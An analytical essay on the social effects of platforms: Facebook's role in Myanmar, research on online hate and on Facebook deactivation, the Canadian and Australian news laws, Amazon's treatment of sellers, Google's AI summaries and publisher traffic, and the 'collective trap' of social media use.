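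Facebook could have afforded to hire reviewers sooner. Hiring 100 of them at $50,000 each would have cost $5 million a year, and the company made a profit of $3.7 billion in 2015. Tufekci, who had urged Facebook to hire local experts, told Frontline that her friends on its policy teams often agreed with her but had little power. Others asked whether she really wanted Facebook to become a "minister of truth". In her view, its leaders resisted hiring staff who understood each country because they thought they were in the technology business, where one program should work for a billion people.

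### The army's pages

In October 2018 The New York Times reported that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret army operation on Facebook. They built pages about pop stars and other entertainment, gathered large followings and then used the pages to spread false stories about Muslims.

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has since examined this network. On 19 November 2026 it ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, in a case brought by The Gambia. The evidence showed that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 people, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). More than 700,000 others fled to Bangladesh. According to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026), the judges looked at 43 Facebook pages that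 the army ran or had links to. Between July and December 2017, 36 of them carried more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech, some of it calling the Rohingya animals. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

The court treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence that the army intended genocide, and found that, together with discriminatory laws, it had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But the judges voted fourteen to one to reject the claim that the posts were themselves direct and public incitement to genocide. They were not satisfied that the posts showed a specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or directly called for their destruction. The court has no power to judge companies, so it made no finding about Facebook's liability.

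In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the chair of a UN investigation, said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media", Time reported. The full report that September used a milder word, "significant", for social media's role in spreading hate speech, according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The investigators also described using Facebook's complaints system to report a post that called a human rights worker a traitor, under which users had called for his death. Facebook replied to each of their four complaints that the post broke no rules, and it took weeks and several emails to get it removed.

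Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. Warofka (2018), summarising the review for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, wrote that it had concluded that before 2018 Facebook "weren't doing enough" to stop people from using it to incite violence. Newspapers reported this as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the review "anodyne" and said it read quite differently from the coverage. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* attributes much of the problem to conditions in the country, where most people were still learning to judge what they read online and a minority of users wanted to incite violence. That description is fair, but critics had been telling Facebook the same thing since 2013.

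### Older and larger causes

Myanmar's persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook. Army operations drove about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. A 1982 law left most of them without citizenship. In 2012, when only about 1% of the population was online, violence in Rakhine State forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. Soldiers can also burn villages because they are ordered to, without any influence from Facebook. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) considers hate speech alongside discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forced displacement.

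This is a strong argument against the claim that Facebook caused the genocide. It is weaker against the claim that Facebook made matters worse, because the army had hundreds of staff working on its pages for years and presumably expected some benefit. The most likely effect was on civilians, some of whom joined the attacks and many more of whom approved of them, so the elected government came under little pressure at home to stop the army. Measuring that effect would require comparing otherwise similar parts of Myanmar with more and less access to Facebook, which nobody has done. It is therefore easier to defend calling Facebook's role "significant" than calling it "determining".

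### The lawsuits

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion, arguing that Facebook's ranking rewarded hatred. The Ninth Circuit illustrated their theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and a false claim about a Rohingya plot. The false claim gets more comments and angry reactions, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more conspiracy stories and fewer recipes.

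The court never tested whether this had happened. On 28 April 2026 it dismissed the case under Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects online companies from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The judges held that choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing, though all three wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had interpreted the law too broadly. The refugees' argument about the English-only reporting tool might have survived, because the same court had allowed some claims over faulty systems for reporting posts in 2025. But their lawyers mentioned the tool only once in their opening brief, and so lost the right to rely on it.

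The refugees asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request in June, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026). The Ninth Circuit still applied the old reading of the law in November, to a claim about sex trafficking on Instagram in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026).

A similar suit over Ethiopia's civil war has moved even more slowly. Abrham Meareg says Facebook promoted posts that gave the address of his father, a chemistry professor, and called for his murder. Gunmen shot the professor outside his home in 2021. Meareg sued in Kenya in 2022, and no court had heard the case by August 2026, according to *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

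### Hate crime in Germany and Russia

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. They measured how heated the subject was each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in similar towns where fewer did.

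Something else about those towns might have been responsible, so Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet broke down. Suppose that in a heated week a town with many users normally has three attacks and a similar town with few users has two. An outage doesn't change the towns' politics or their number of refugees, so if those were the cause, the gap should stay the same when people can't get onto Facebook. Müller and Schwarz found that such gaps shrank during outages, as they should if Facebook helps to spread the hostility.

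Outages are close to random, which makes this much better evidence than a simple correlation. The measure of Facebook use is weaker. Facebook does not publish local figures, so the researchers estimated them from people who were active on particular pages, including those of the AfD and the chocolate spread Nutella. There were also only a few major outages to compare.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) studied VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, using chance differences in how early it reached each city. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, and his fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University were among the first to join. Their friends back home joined early too, so VKontakte got a head start in those cities. The researchers compared these cities with others that had sent students to the same university a few years earlier or later. The two groups should be alike except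 that one got VKontakte sooner.

Ethnic hate crimes were more common where more people used VKontakte, but only in cities where a nationalist party had done well in 2003, before the network existed. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped violent people find one another. If the same holds elsewhere, a social network would have been especially dangerous in Myanmar, where hostility to the Rohingya was widespread. But both studies are about crimes by civilians, so we can infer little from them about what an army does.

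### A week without Facebook in Bosnia

Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) recruited about 350 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs fought a war in the 1990s, and had a randomly chosen half leave the site for a week in July 2019. The week included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when people post a lot about the war. Those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

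The change came mainly from people who lived among their own ethnic group, for whom Facebook may have been one of the few places to meet people from other groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Cyprus, they found no significant effect on ethnic attitudes overall. Neither experiment supports the idea that leaving Facebook makes people more tolerant, though a week is a very short time.

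This is consistent with the German and Russian studies, because very few people commit hate crimes. If a network helps ten violent men in a city of 100,000 to organise, there may be several more attacks while the average resident's opinions stay the same.

A much larger test is under way. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down their social media use for two weeks. They will measure attitudes to other groups, exposure to online hostility, news knowledge and well-being, and compare the effects in richer and poorer countries and in stronger and weaker democracies. The journal Nature accepted the plan in advance, so it can't reject the paper for finding no effect. Data collection was due to run through 2026, and there are no results yet. Rathje and colleagues have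 also withheld the results of their pilots, with 894 people in three countries, because they want academics and the public to predict the outcome.

### Rumours without a ranked feed

In 2018 Indian crowds killed more than 20 people rumoured to be child kidnappers. Many of the rumours spread on WhatsApp. On 1 July a crowd in Rainpada, a village in Maharashtra, beat five men to death. One widely shared video seemed to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a child. Somebody had cut it from a Pakistani safety film and left out the ending, in which the rider brings the child back.

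WhatsApp shows messages in the order they arrive, not in a ranked feed, and encrypts them so that the company can't read them. People forwarded the video because it frightened them, and their relatives believed it partly because it came from family. WhatsApp helped it spread by allowing large groups and making forwarding easy. In July 2018 it limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It later extended the limit to the rest of the world and said that forwarding had fallen by about a quarter.

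A similar scare spread in Myanmar in September 2017 through chain messages on Facebook Messenger. Some warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, while others warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. The crimes in the Russian study took place between 2007 and 2015, before VKontakte introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Ranking may well make things worse, as the Rohingya plaintiffs argue, but a chronological feed would not have prevented these cases.

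Rumours can also spread without a dominant company. In August 2012 thousands of people from India's north-east fled Bangalore and other cities after rumours spread by text message that Muslims would attack them. Text messages use a common standard, and many phone companies carry them. The government temporarily banned bulk texts, much as WhatsApp later limited forwarding.

### One company and one language

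More competition might not have helped Myanmar. A smaller network would have earned little there and might not have hired any Burmese reviewers. Hatred of the Rohingya also spreads where people have several platforms. According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), it is surging in other Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live, and companies have cut back on moderation.

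Concentration made the neglect more dangerous. If Myanmar's users had been split evenly among ten services, and five of those had ignored Burmese, half the users would still have been on a service that monitored posts in Burmese. With one dominant service, a staffing decision in California affected nearly everyone online. The army also had only one site to infiltrate, and people who saw a rumour there had few other places to check it.

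The same dependence caused trouble in countries at peace. In October 2017 Facebook tested a separate feed for publishers' posts in six small countries, including Sri Lanka and Cambodia. The test took most news out of people's main feed. Tufekci told Frontline that anyone "slightly informed" about these countries would not have picked them. Journalists there complained to her that they could no longer compete with false stories, which were taking over as a result.

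On the other hand, a dominant platform can act against a whole propaganda network at once. On 27 August 2018 Facebook removed army-linked pages and accounts, including those of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Together they had almost 12 million followers, and Facebook could already have removed them when the massacres began a year earlier.

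## What became of the publishers and sellers who depended on platforms?

The publishers in Sri Lanka and Cambodia that lost readers in Facebook's 2017 test had no say in it, and businesses in richer countries have had similar experiences. Many found customers through a platform, came to rely on it and then got worse terms. News publishers lost most of their visibility on Facebook after 2021 and are now losing visits from Google. But newspapers had lost a large part of their advertising before Facebook was earning much money, and publishers' websites have usually lost far fewer visitors than you would expect from any one platform's figures.

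### From good terms to bad ones

A new platform needs businesses as well as users, so it treats both well. Its power over the businesses grows as their alternatives shrink. Suppose a toy seller earns $30,000 a year through a platform and could earn $25,000 from her own website. If the platform takes more than $5,000 extra from her, she will leave. Five years later, most of her customers search for toys on the platform first, and her website would earn her only $10,000. The platform can now take almost $20,000 extra, even if its service hasn't improved.

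The writer and activist Cory Doctorow calls this process "enshittification". *Tiktok's enshittification*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Pluralistic, describes how a platform serves its users well until they can't easily leave. The platform then makes the service worse for them to attract business customers, and once those customers depend on it too, it keeps the gains for its shareholders. In his account, Amazon sold goods below cost to win shoppers, drew in sellers with low commissions, and later raised its fees and sold the top places in its search results. Facebook filled users' feeds with publishers' articles, then cut the publishers' free reach and raised the price of advertising.

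Doctorow's last stage for platforms is "Then, they die". The economist Paul Krugman, in *The General Theory of Enshittification*, suspects this is wishful thinking, and the evidence so far supports him. Doctorow called Facebook "terminally enshittified" in 2023, but its owner still sells more digital advertising than any company except Google. Krugman also points out that economists already had the term "penetration pricing" for setting low prices at first and raising them later.

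The rest of the theory is hard to test, because almost any change to a platform makes it worse for somebody. But it does imply that terms should get worse mainly where customers are locked in, and improve when rivals or laws make it easier to leave. A platform that treated locked-in customers well for decades, or one that got worse just as serious competition arrived, would count against it.

### Facebook's changes of plan

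In May 2015 Facebook launched Instant Articles, which let publishers put whole articles inside its app, where they loaded faster than web pages. Publishers kept all the revenue from advertisements they sold themselves and 70% from those Facebook sold. Doctorow says Facebook had choked off traffic to publishers that posted only excerpts and links, to push them into supplying the full text, but he gives no data for this. Some publishers were able to leave. The New York Times and The Guardian had dropped the format by 2017, though they had loyal readers and subscribers that smaller publishers lacked.

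Facebook also promoted video, and in 2016 it paid publishers and celebrities to make live broadcasts. That September it admitted that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos, probably by 60% to 80%. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of the number who started the video. If 40 people leave after one second and 60 watch for ten seconds, the true average is 6.4 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high.

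Several publishers, including Mic and MTV News, laid off writers in 2017 to focus on video, but few attracted the audience they had hoped for. Doctorow says Facebook defrauded publishers into this "pivot to video". But Facebook had disclosed the error in its video figures before many of these layoffs, and publishers had another reason to switch, since video advertisements sold for higher prices than those beside text. Advertisers who sued over the figures said the true error was much larger and that Facebook had known about it for over a year. Facebook denied this and settled the suit for $40 million in 2019.

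In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts from friends and family. Zuckerberg expected news to fall from about 5% of the feed to 4%. A larger change came later, although publishers remember the 2018 announcement as the moment Facebook abandoned them. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) counted reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers did not post less. Reactions to pages run by shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations rose by 78% over the same years, so people had not simply lost interest in Facebook.

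The cuts fell hardest on low-quality news sources, as many of Facebook's critics had wanted. Facebook ended the policy in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality news. Publishers had no control over either change. Yet Talaga and colleagues also found that some of these outlets' websites kept a fairly stable number of visitors while the reactions collapsed, so Facebook had become less important to those outlets than it looked.

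### Where the newspapers' money went

American newspapers' print advertising revenue fell from $47.4 billion in 2005 to $24.8 billion in 2009, according to their trade association. Almost half of the loss, about $11 billion, was in classified advertisements for jobs, homes and used cars. These had moved to Craigslist, which charged nothing for most listings, and to specialised websites. Facebook's total revenue in 2009 was less than $1 billion, so it can't have caused much of the loss. Google was already large, but someone selling a used car was more likely to use Craigslist than to buy a search advertisement. The recession accounted for some of the rest of the loss.

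The platforms better explain the decline in the 2010s, when newspapers' advertising revenue kept falling as the economy recovered. Google and Facebook let advertisers choose who would see an advertisement and measure how many people clicked on it. Google also took a share of the revenue from many advertisements on publishers' own sites. An American court ruled in 2025 that it had illegally monopolised parts of the technology used to sell them.

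Still, most of the platforms' income had never gone to newspapers. American advertisers spent about $125 billion online in 2019, roughly twice what newspapers had earned from advertising in their best year, after adjusting for inflation. Newspapers would have lost their classified advertisements even if many small companies had shared the online market, because Craigslist's main advantage was that it was free.

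### Canada without news on Facebook

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta avoided the law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada, and the block was complete by 9 August 2023. The block is a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not control but can use to study what happens when a platform withdraws.

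A year later, Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services and 43% across all major social media, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024). They had regained very little of it on other platforms. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting on any platform.

Local outlets outside large cities suffered most after Meta blocked news in Canada. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the six months before the block with the six months after, and found that engagement with local outlets' posts fell by 89% in rural areas and mid-sized cities but by 48% in large cities. Few small newsrooms could afford to make videos for YouTube or TikTok. Several big owners of local papers were also in financial trouble at the time, so the block was not the only cause. Outlets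 that stopped posting had not necessarily closed.

Engagement also differs from readership. In *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, published on Pixel Envy, the blogger Nick Heer checked estimates of website traffic. Over a year, visits had fallen by 6.7% for the public broadcaster CBC and by 27.8% for the Toronto Star, but had risen by 20.4% for the National Post. None of the losses he found came near 43%. These are large outlets, though, and the estimates show little about a weekly paper whose readers mostly found it on Facebook.

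In July 2024 only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, and 70% of Facebook users said they still used the site for news. Some were getting it from screenshots of articles, which don't bring the publisher any visits. In the political groups that the researchers followed, screenshots tripled within four months and drew as much engagement as links had before.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory found no sign that people had replaced the missing news, but it looked only at social media and so would have missed anyone who went straight to a news site. By 2026, 41% of Facebook users knew about the block. Of the Facebook and Instagram users who knew, 45% told Lavigne and colleagues that they had started visiting news websites directly. People often exaggerate how much news they read, and those who know about the block probably care more about news than most.

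Meta lost very little, since 86% of Canadians were still using Facebook or Instagram every month in 2024. That has given it a strong position in its talks with the government. Heer's *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026) reports that the block was still in force in early November 2026, and that Meta hoped to bring news back by the end of the year as part of a trade deal between Canada and the United States. *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break for Meta* (2026), a letter from the trade union Unifor to the culture minister, objects to an exemption for Meta that the government had reportedly nearly agreed to before trade talks collapsed in August. Michael Geist's *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (2026) argues that Canada has largely given up on making platforms pay. Canada's 2026 budget includes about C$1.5 billion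 of public money for culture and news.

### Australia's bargaining code

Australia had tried something similar two years earlier, with more success at first. Under its News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, the government may "designate" a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. If they can't agree, each side names a price and an arbitrator picks one of the two. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to make moderate ones.

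Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, then restored it after the government amended the law to take existing deals into account. The government never designated a platform under the law, but the threat that it would was enough to make Google and Facebook sign private deals with publishers, worth an estimated A$200 million or more a year. The terms were secret, and the platforms chose whom to pay. Facebook refused to make a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster, or with The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public.

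In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. In December the government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. Such a charge removes the advantage of blocking news, because the platform would owe the money either way. Canada's law had no such protection. The fall in reactions to news in the United States suggests that Meta also needed news less by 2023 than it had in 2021.

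### Amazon's sellers

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of running an illegal monopoly. The FTC says Amazon takes close to half of every dollar from a typical seller who uses its warehouses and delivery. The agency quotes one seller as saying "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it". It also alleges that Amazon fills search results with advertisements and makes it hard for sellers to qualify for Prime, its fast-delivery membership, unless they buy its delivery service.

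Another allegation is that Amazon punishes sellers for charging less elsewhere by removing their offers from the "Buy Box", the part of a product page where most shoppers click to buy. Suppose a seller needs $10 from each toy to cover its costs and make a profit. If Amazon takes half the price, the seller must charge $20 there. On a website where fees and delivery take only a quarter, it could charge $13.33. But if it would lose the Buy Box by charging less, it may charge $20 on both sites. Amazon's fees would then raise prices even for people who never shop on Amazon.

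Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, replied that sellers are free to do without its delivery and advertising services, and that no shop wants to promote a bad price. He predicted that the FTC's demands would lead to higher prices and slower deliveries. He has a point about the fees, because they include storage and delivery that sellers would otherwise have to buy elsewhere. Doctorow therefore exaggerates when he calls the whole amount "junk fees". Zapolsky's argument that the services are optional is weaker if sellers who decline them become hard to find. The trial is due in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*.

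Advertising has become a larger part of what sellers pay. Doctorow put Amazon's advertising business at $31 billion in 2023, and the trade publication Retail Dive reports that it reached nearly $70 billion in 2025. In 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought another case against Amazon, accusing it of adding hidden charges to its advertising auctions. An advertiser who bid $2 for a click when the next bid was $1 expected to pay $1.01, but the alleged charges raised the price. The FTC says they brought in tens of billions of dollars. Amazon answers that advertisers set their own maximum price for a click. It also says few people took the training courses that the FTC cites as misleading, according to PPC Land.

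### Answers instead of links

Since May 2024, Google has shown many American users an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, above the usual search results. Google says the summaries help people find things and send them to useful pages through links. Earlier research gives this some support. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) notes that visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain. But Google News users had to click a headline to read the story, whereas an AI summary may already answer their question.

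*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the best evidence, from an experiment in early 2026. 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that, for two weeks, hid Google's AI summaries from one randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. When a summary appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary results, according to the researchers' later article in ProMarket. Searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, so Google's advertisers didn't lose visits as publishers did. People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches than people who didn't.

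Summaries appeared in about 42% of searches. If the other searches produce as many clicks, publishers lose about a sixth of their visits from Google overall. The real loss may be smaller, because many searches without a summary are for a particular website, which people nearly always click on.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. They compared search visits to English articles with those to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly didn't have the summaries in 2024. The English articles lost about 5% of their search visits. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, so if American readers account for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12% to 14%.

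Visits from Google search to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026). Google's AI summaries probably caused much of this fall, but *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that newspapers were already losing direct visits before Google introduced the summaries. Total traffic has fallen less than search traffic. A publisher that gets a quarter of its visits from Google, for example, loses a tenth of its total when those visits fall by 40%. Publishers' page views dropped by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which is normal for the year after an election, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

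When Google made this change, chatbots were giving it its most serious competition in years, but that competition was for users. Publishers had no comparable alternative, because chatbots still supplied less than 1% of the page views that reached them from other sites. The timing of the change therefore does not necessarily contradict Doctorow's theory, though it seems to.

Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's summaries. This may not help much, according to ProMarket, because if one newspaper opts out, Google can still write a summary from other sources, and readers will still be less likely to click on anything. A newspaper that stays in gains little, because people click on the sources cited in a summary in only about 1% of visits, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Google could pay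 for the content instead, but large publishers are better placed to negotiate such deals, and small ones have lost the most search traffic.

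## Are users worse off, and if so why do they stay?

Many sellers stay on Amazon because their customers are there, and many people stay on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because their friends are. Adults who leave for a few weeks feel slightly better on average, yet most want a substantial payment to leave. An experiment with American students suggests one reason is that being the only person missing from a platform can be worse than using it, even for someone who wishes it didn't exist. The evidence on teenagers is weaker, and the court cases of 2026 haven't settled whether social media caused the decline in their mental health.

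### The price of a better month

In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to give up the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those who had asked for lower amounts to leave. Four weeks later, they were happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed than those who had stayed. The overall difference was about 0.09 standard deviations. Yet the median amount they wanted for another four weeks away was still about $86.

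Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, suggests several reasons why people who felt better after a month off Facebook still wanted $86 to stay off for another. They may have stuck close to the first figure they gave. The improvement was small, so they may not have noticed it or connected it with leaving Facebook. They may also care about things that don't make them happier. Those who left knew less about politics, for example, and some people will accept being a little sadder to keep in touch with their families.

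The price people put on Facebook also depends heavily on how the researcher asks. In a national survey by Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 a month to stop. People often demand about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here they demanded about 20 times as much. Some were probably protesting against being charged for something that had always been free. Others may have thought their time on Facebook was wasted. Neither figure is a good measure of how much Facebook adds to people's lives.

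### A larger test

The largest experiment on well-being is the 2020 election study, which also found that leaving Facebook or Instagram hardly changed people's political attitudes. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports how its roughly 35,000 participants felt. Before and after the experiment, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. People who stayed away for six weeks scored better than those who stayed away for one, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

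An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of 52.4%. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22% as much benefit and leaving Instagram about 15%. The benefit to any one person is small, but a free treatment that works for tens of millions of people would still be worth having.

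Some groups may have benefited more than the average. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, and the benefit of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, and a researcher who compares enough groups will find some differences by chance.

Those who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, which may have reduced the benefit of leaving. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with time offline. On the other hand, participants knew the study was about leaving social media, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

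Smaller experiments give conflicting answers. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) combined ten of them, with 4,674 participants, and found that abstaining had no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that many participants looked at their accounts when they were supposed to be away. The analysis was also too small to detect the effect found in 2020. Even if all ten experiments had measured the same thing in the same way, its estimate would be uncertain by about 0.06 SD in either direction, which is as large as that effect.

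*The effects of social media restriction*, which pools 32 articles, does report a benefit of 0.17 SD, but it includes people who only cut down. The blog post *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, on Shores of Academia, proposes that very short breaks make people feel worse because of withdrawal, which would hide the benefit of longer ones. Lemahieu and colleagues found no link between the length of a break and its effect, though none of their experiments lasted much longer than four weeks. The 2020 figures deserve the most weight, because that experiment was many times larger and Meta could check who had stayed away.

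### The collective trap

All these experiments measure what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what it would be worth to them if everyone left together. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked the usual question: what is the lowest payment you would accept to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stays? The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and a student selected for the study would get it only if it was at least as high as her price. Someone willing to accept $50 gains nothing by asking for $80, and she would miss an offer of $60. The average price was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

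The researchers then told students to imagine that all participants at their university had been offered money to leave, and asked for their price again. It fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram because of the ordinary network effect.

Finally, they asked about a month in which all the participating students, including the person answering, would leave. The average user would *pay* $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence.

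We can put these answers on one scale by setting the value of a month in which nobody at the university uses TikTok at zero. The average user would pay $24 to move from the present to that month, so the present is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. If the others had left, she would still want $39 to follow them, so having TikTok when they don't is worth $39. The table shows the same calculation for both platforms and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone asked to leave would do so.

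| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it and the others don't | +$39 | +$37 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

She controls only her own account, so she can't choose the second row. She can choose only between the last two, and she stays because losing $24 is better than losing $79. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the platform keeps its users.

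Sunstein compares this to a party that you wish the host would cancel. If it goes ahead, you will go, because your friends might take your absence as an insult or become closer without you. Cancelling it would give you a free evening without either risk.

Standard models of network effects, going back to Rohlfs's model of the video telephone, are based on the assumption that other people's use of a product doesn't affect non-users. Under that assumption, if people want a product more as it spreads, it must be getting more useful. Bursztyn and colleagues drop the assumption. Each new user may make TikTok more enjoyable for its other users, but may also make life lonelier for people who aren't on it. Both effects make TikTok harder to leave and help it keep out rivals, but only the first makes people better off.

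Estimates of social media's benefits can count a harm as a benefit. If about 250 million American Facebook users would each want $86 to leave for a month, the site seems to be worth $21.5 billion a month to them. But if much of each $86 is compensation for being left out, the total includes a harm that Facebook creates. For the same reason, a large user base or long hours of use doesn't show that a platform is good for people.

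It also gives companies an incentive to make staying away more unpleasant. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy paper, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. They don't think breaking up a company would necessarily help, since students could feel left out of several small networks as easily as one big one.

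Other evidence also suggests that users are trapped. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something to remove it from their university. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends, users wanted the apps to exist.

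The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. More than half of the Instagram users declined to take part, and those who declined were less likely to want a world without Instagram (39%, compared with 57% of those who agreed). The mass departure would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at about 45%. The TikTok answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 60% of users would have paid to have everyone leave but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

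### When Facebook came to college

If the trap is real, experiments that pay individuals to leave underestimate the harm, because they compare only the last two rows of the table and leave out whatever everyone lost when the platform arrived. A better test would compare whole communities with and without the platform.

Facebook opened at one American college after another in 2004 and 2005, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could use surveys of students' mental health to compare colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that were still waiting. Suppose the share of students who report depression rises from 20% to 23% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 21% at a similar college without it. A one-point rise would probably have happened at the first college anyway, so the effect of Facebook is the remaining two points.

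With this method, Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020. That fits the idea of a trap, but the difference could also arise because the users in 2004 were all students and the site was very different. It had no News Feed, so a ranked feed can't have caused the harm. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely cause was that students compared their lives unfavourably with their classmates'.

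### The dispute over teenagers

Depression among teenagers, especially girls, rose in the United States and several other Western countries after about 2012, when smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for a connection in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In the World Happiness Report (2026), he and Zach Rausch separate two questions: whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents, and whether it was a substantial cause of the rise in mental illness.

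Haidt and Rausch make a stronger case on safety than on depression and anxiety. The safety harms include cyberbullying and "sextortion", in which criminals blackmail teenagers with sexual images. These happen on the platforms themselves, so linking them to the platforms requires no statistical analysis. For depression and anxiety, Haidt and Rausch rely on surveys, experiments and natural experiments such as Facebook's arrival at colleges. They argue that harms on this scale would be enough to affect national trends.

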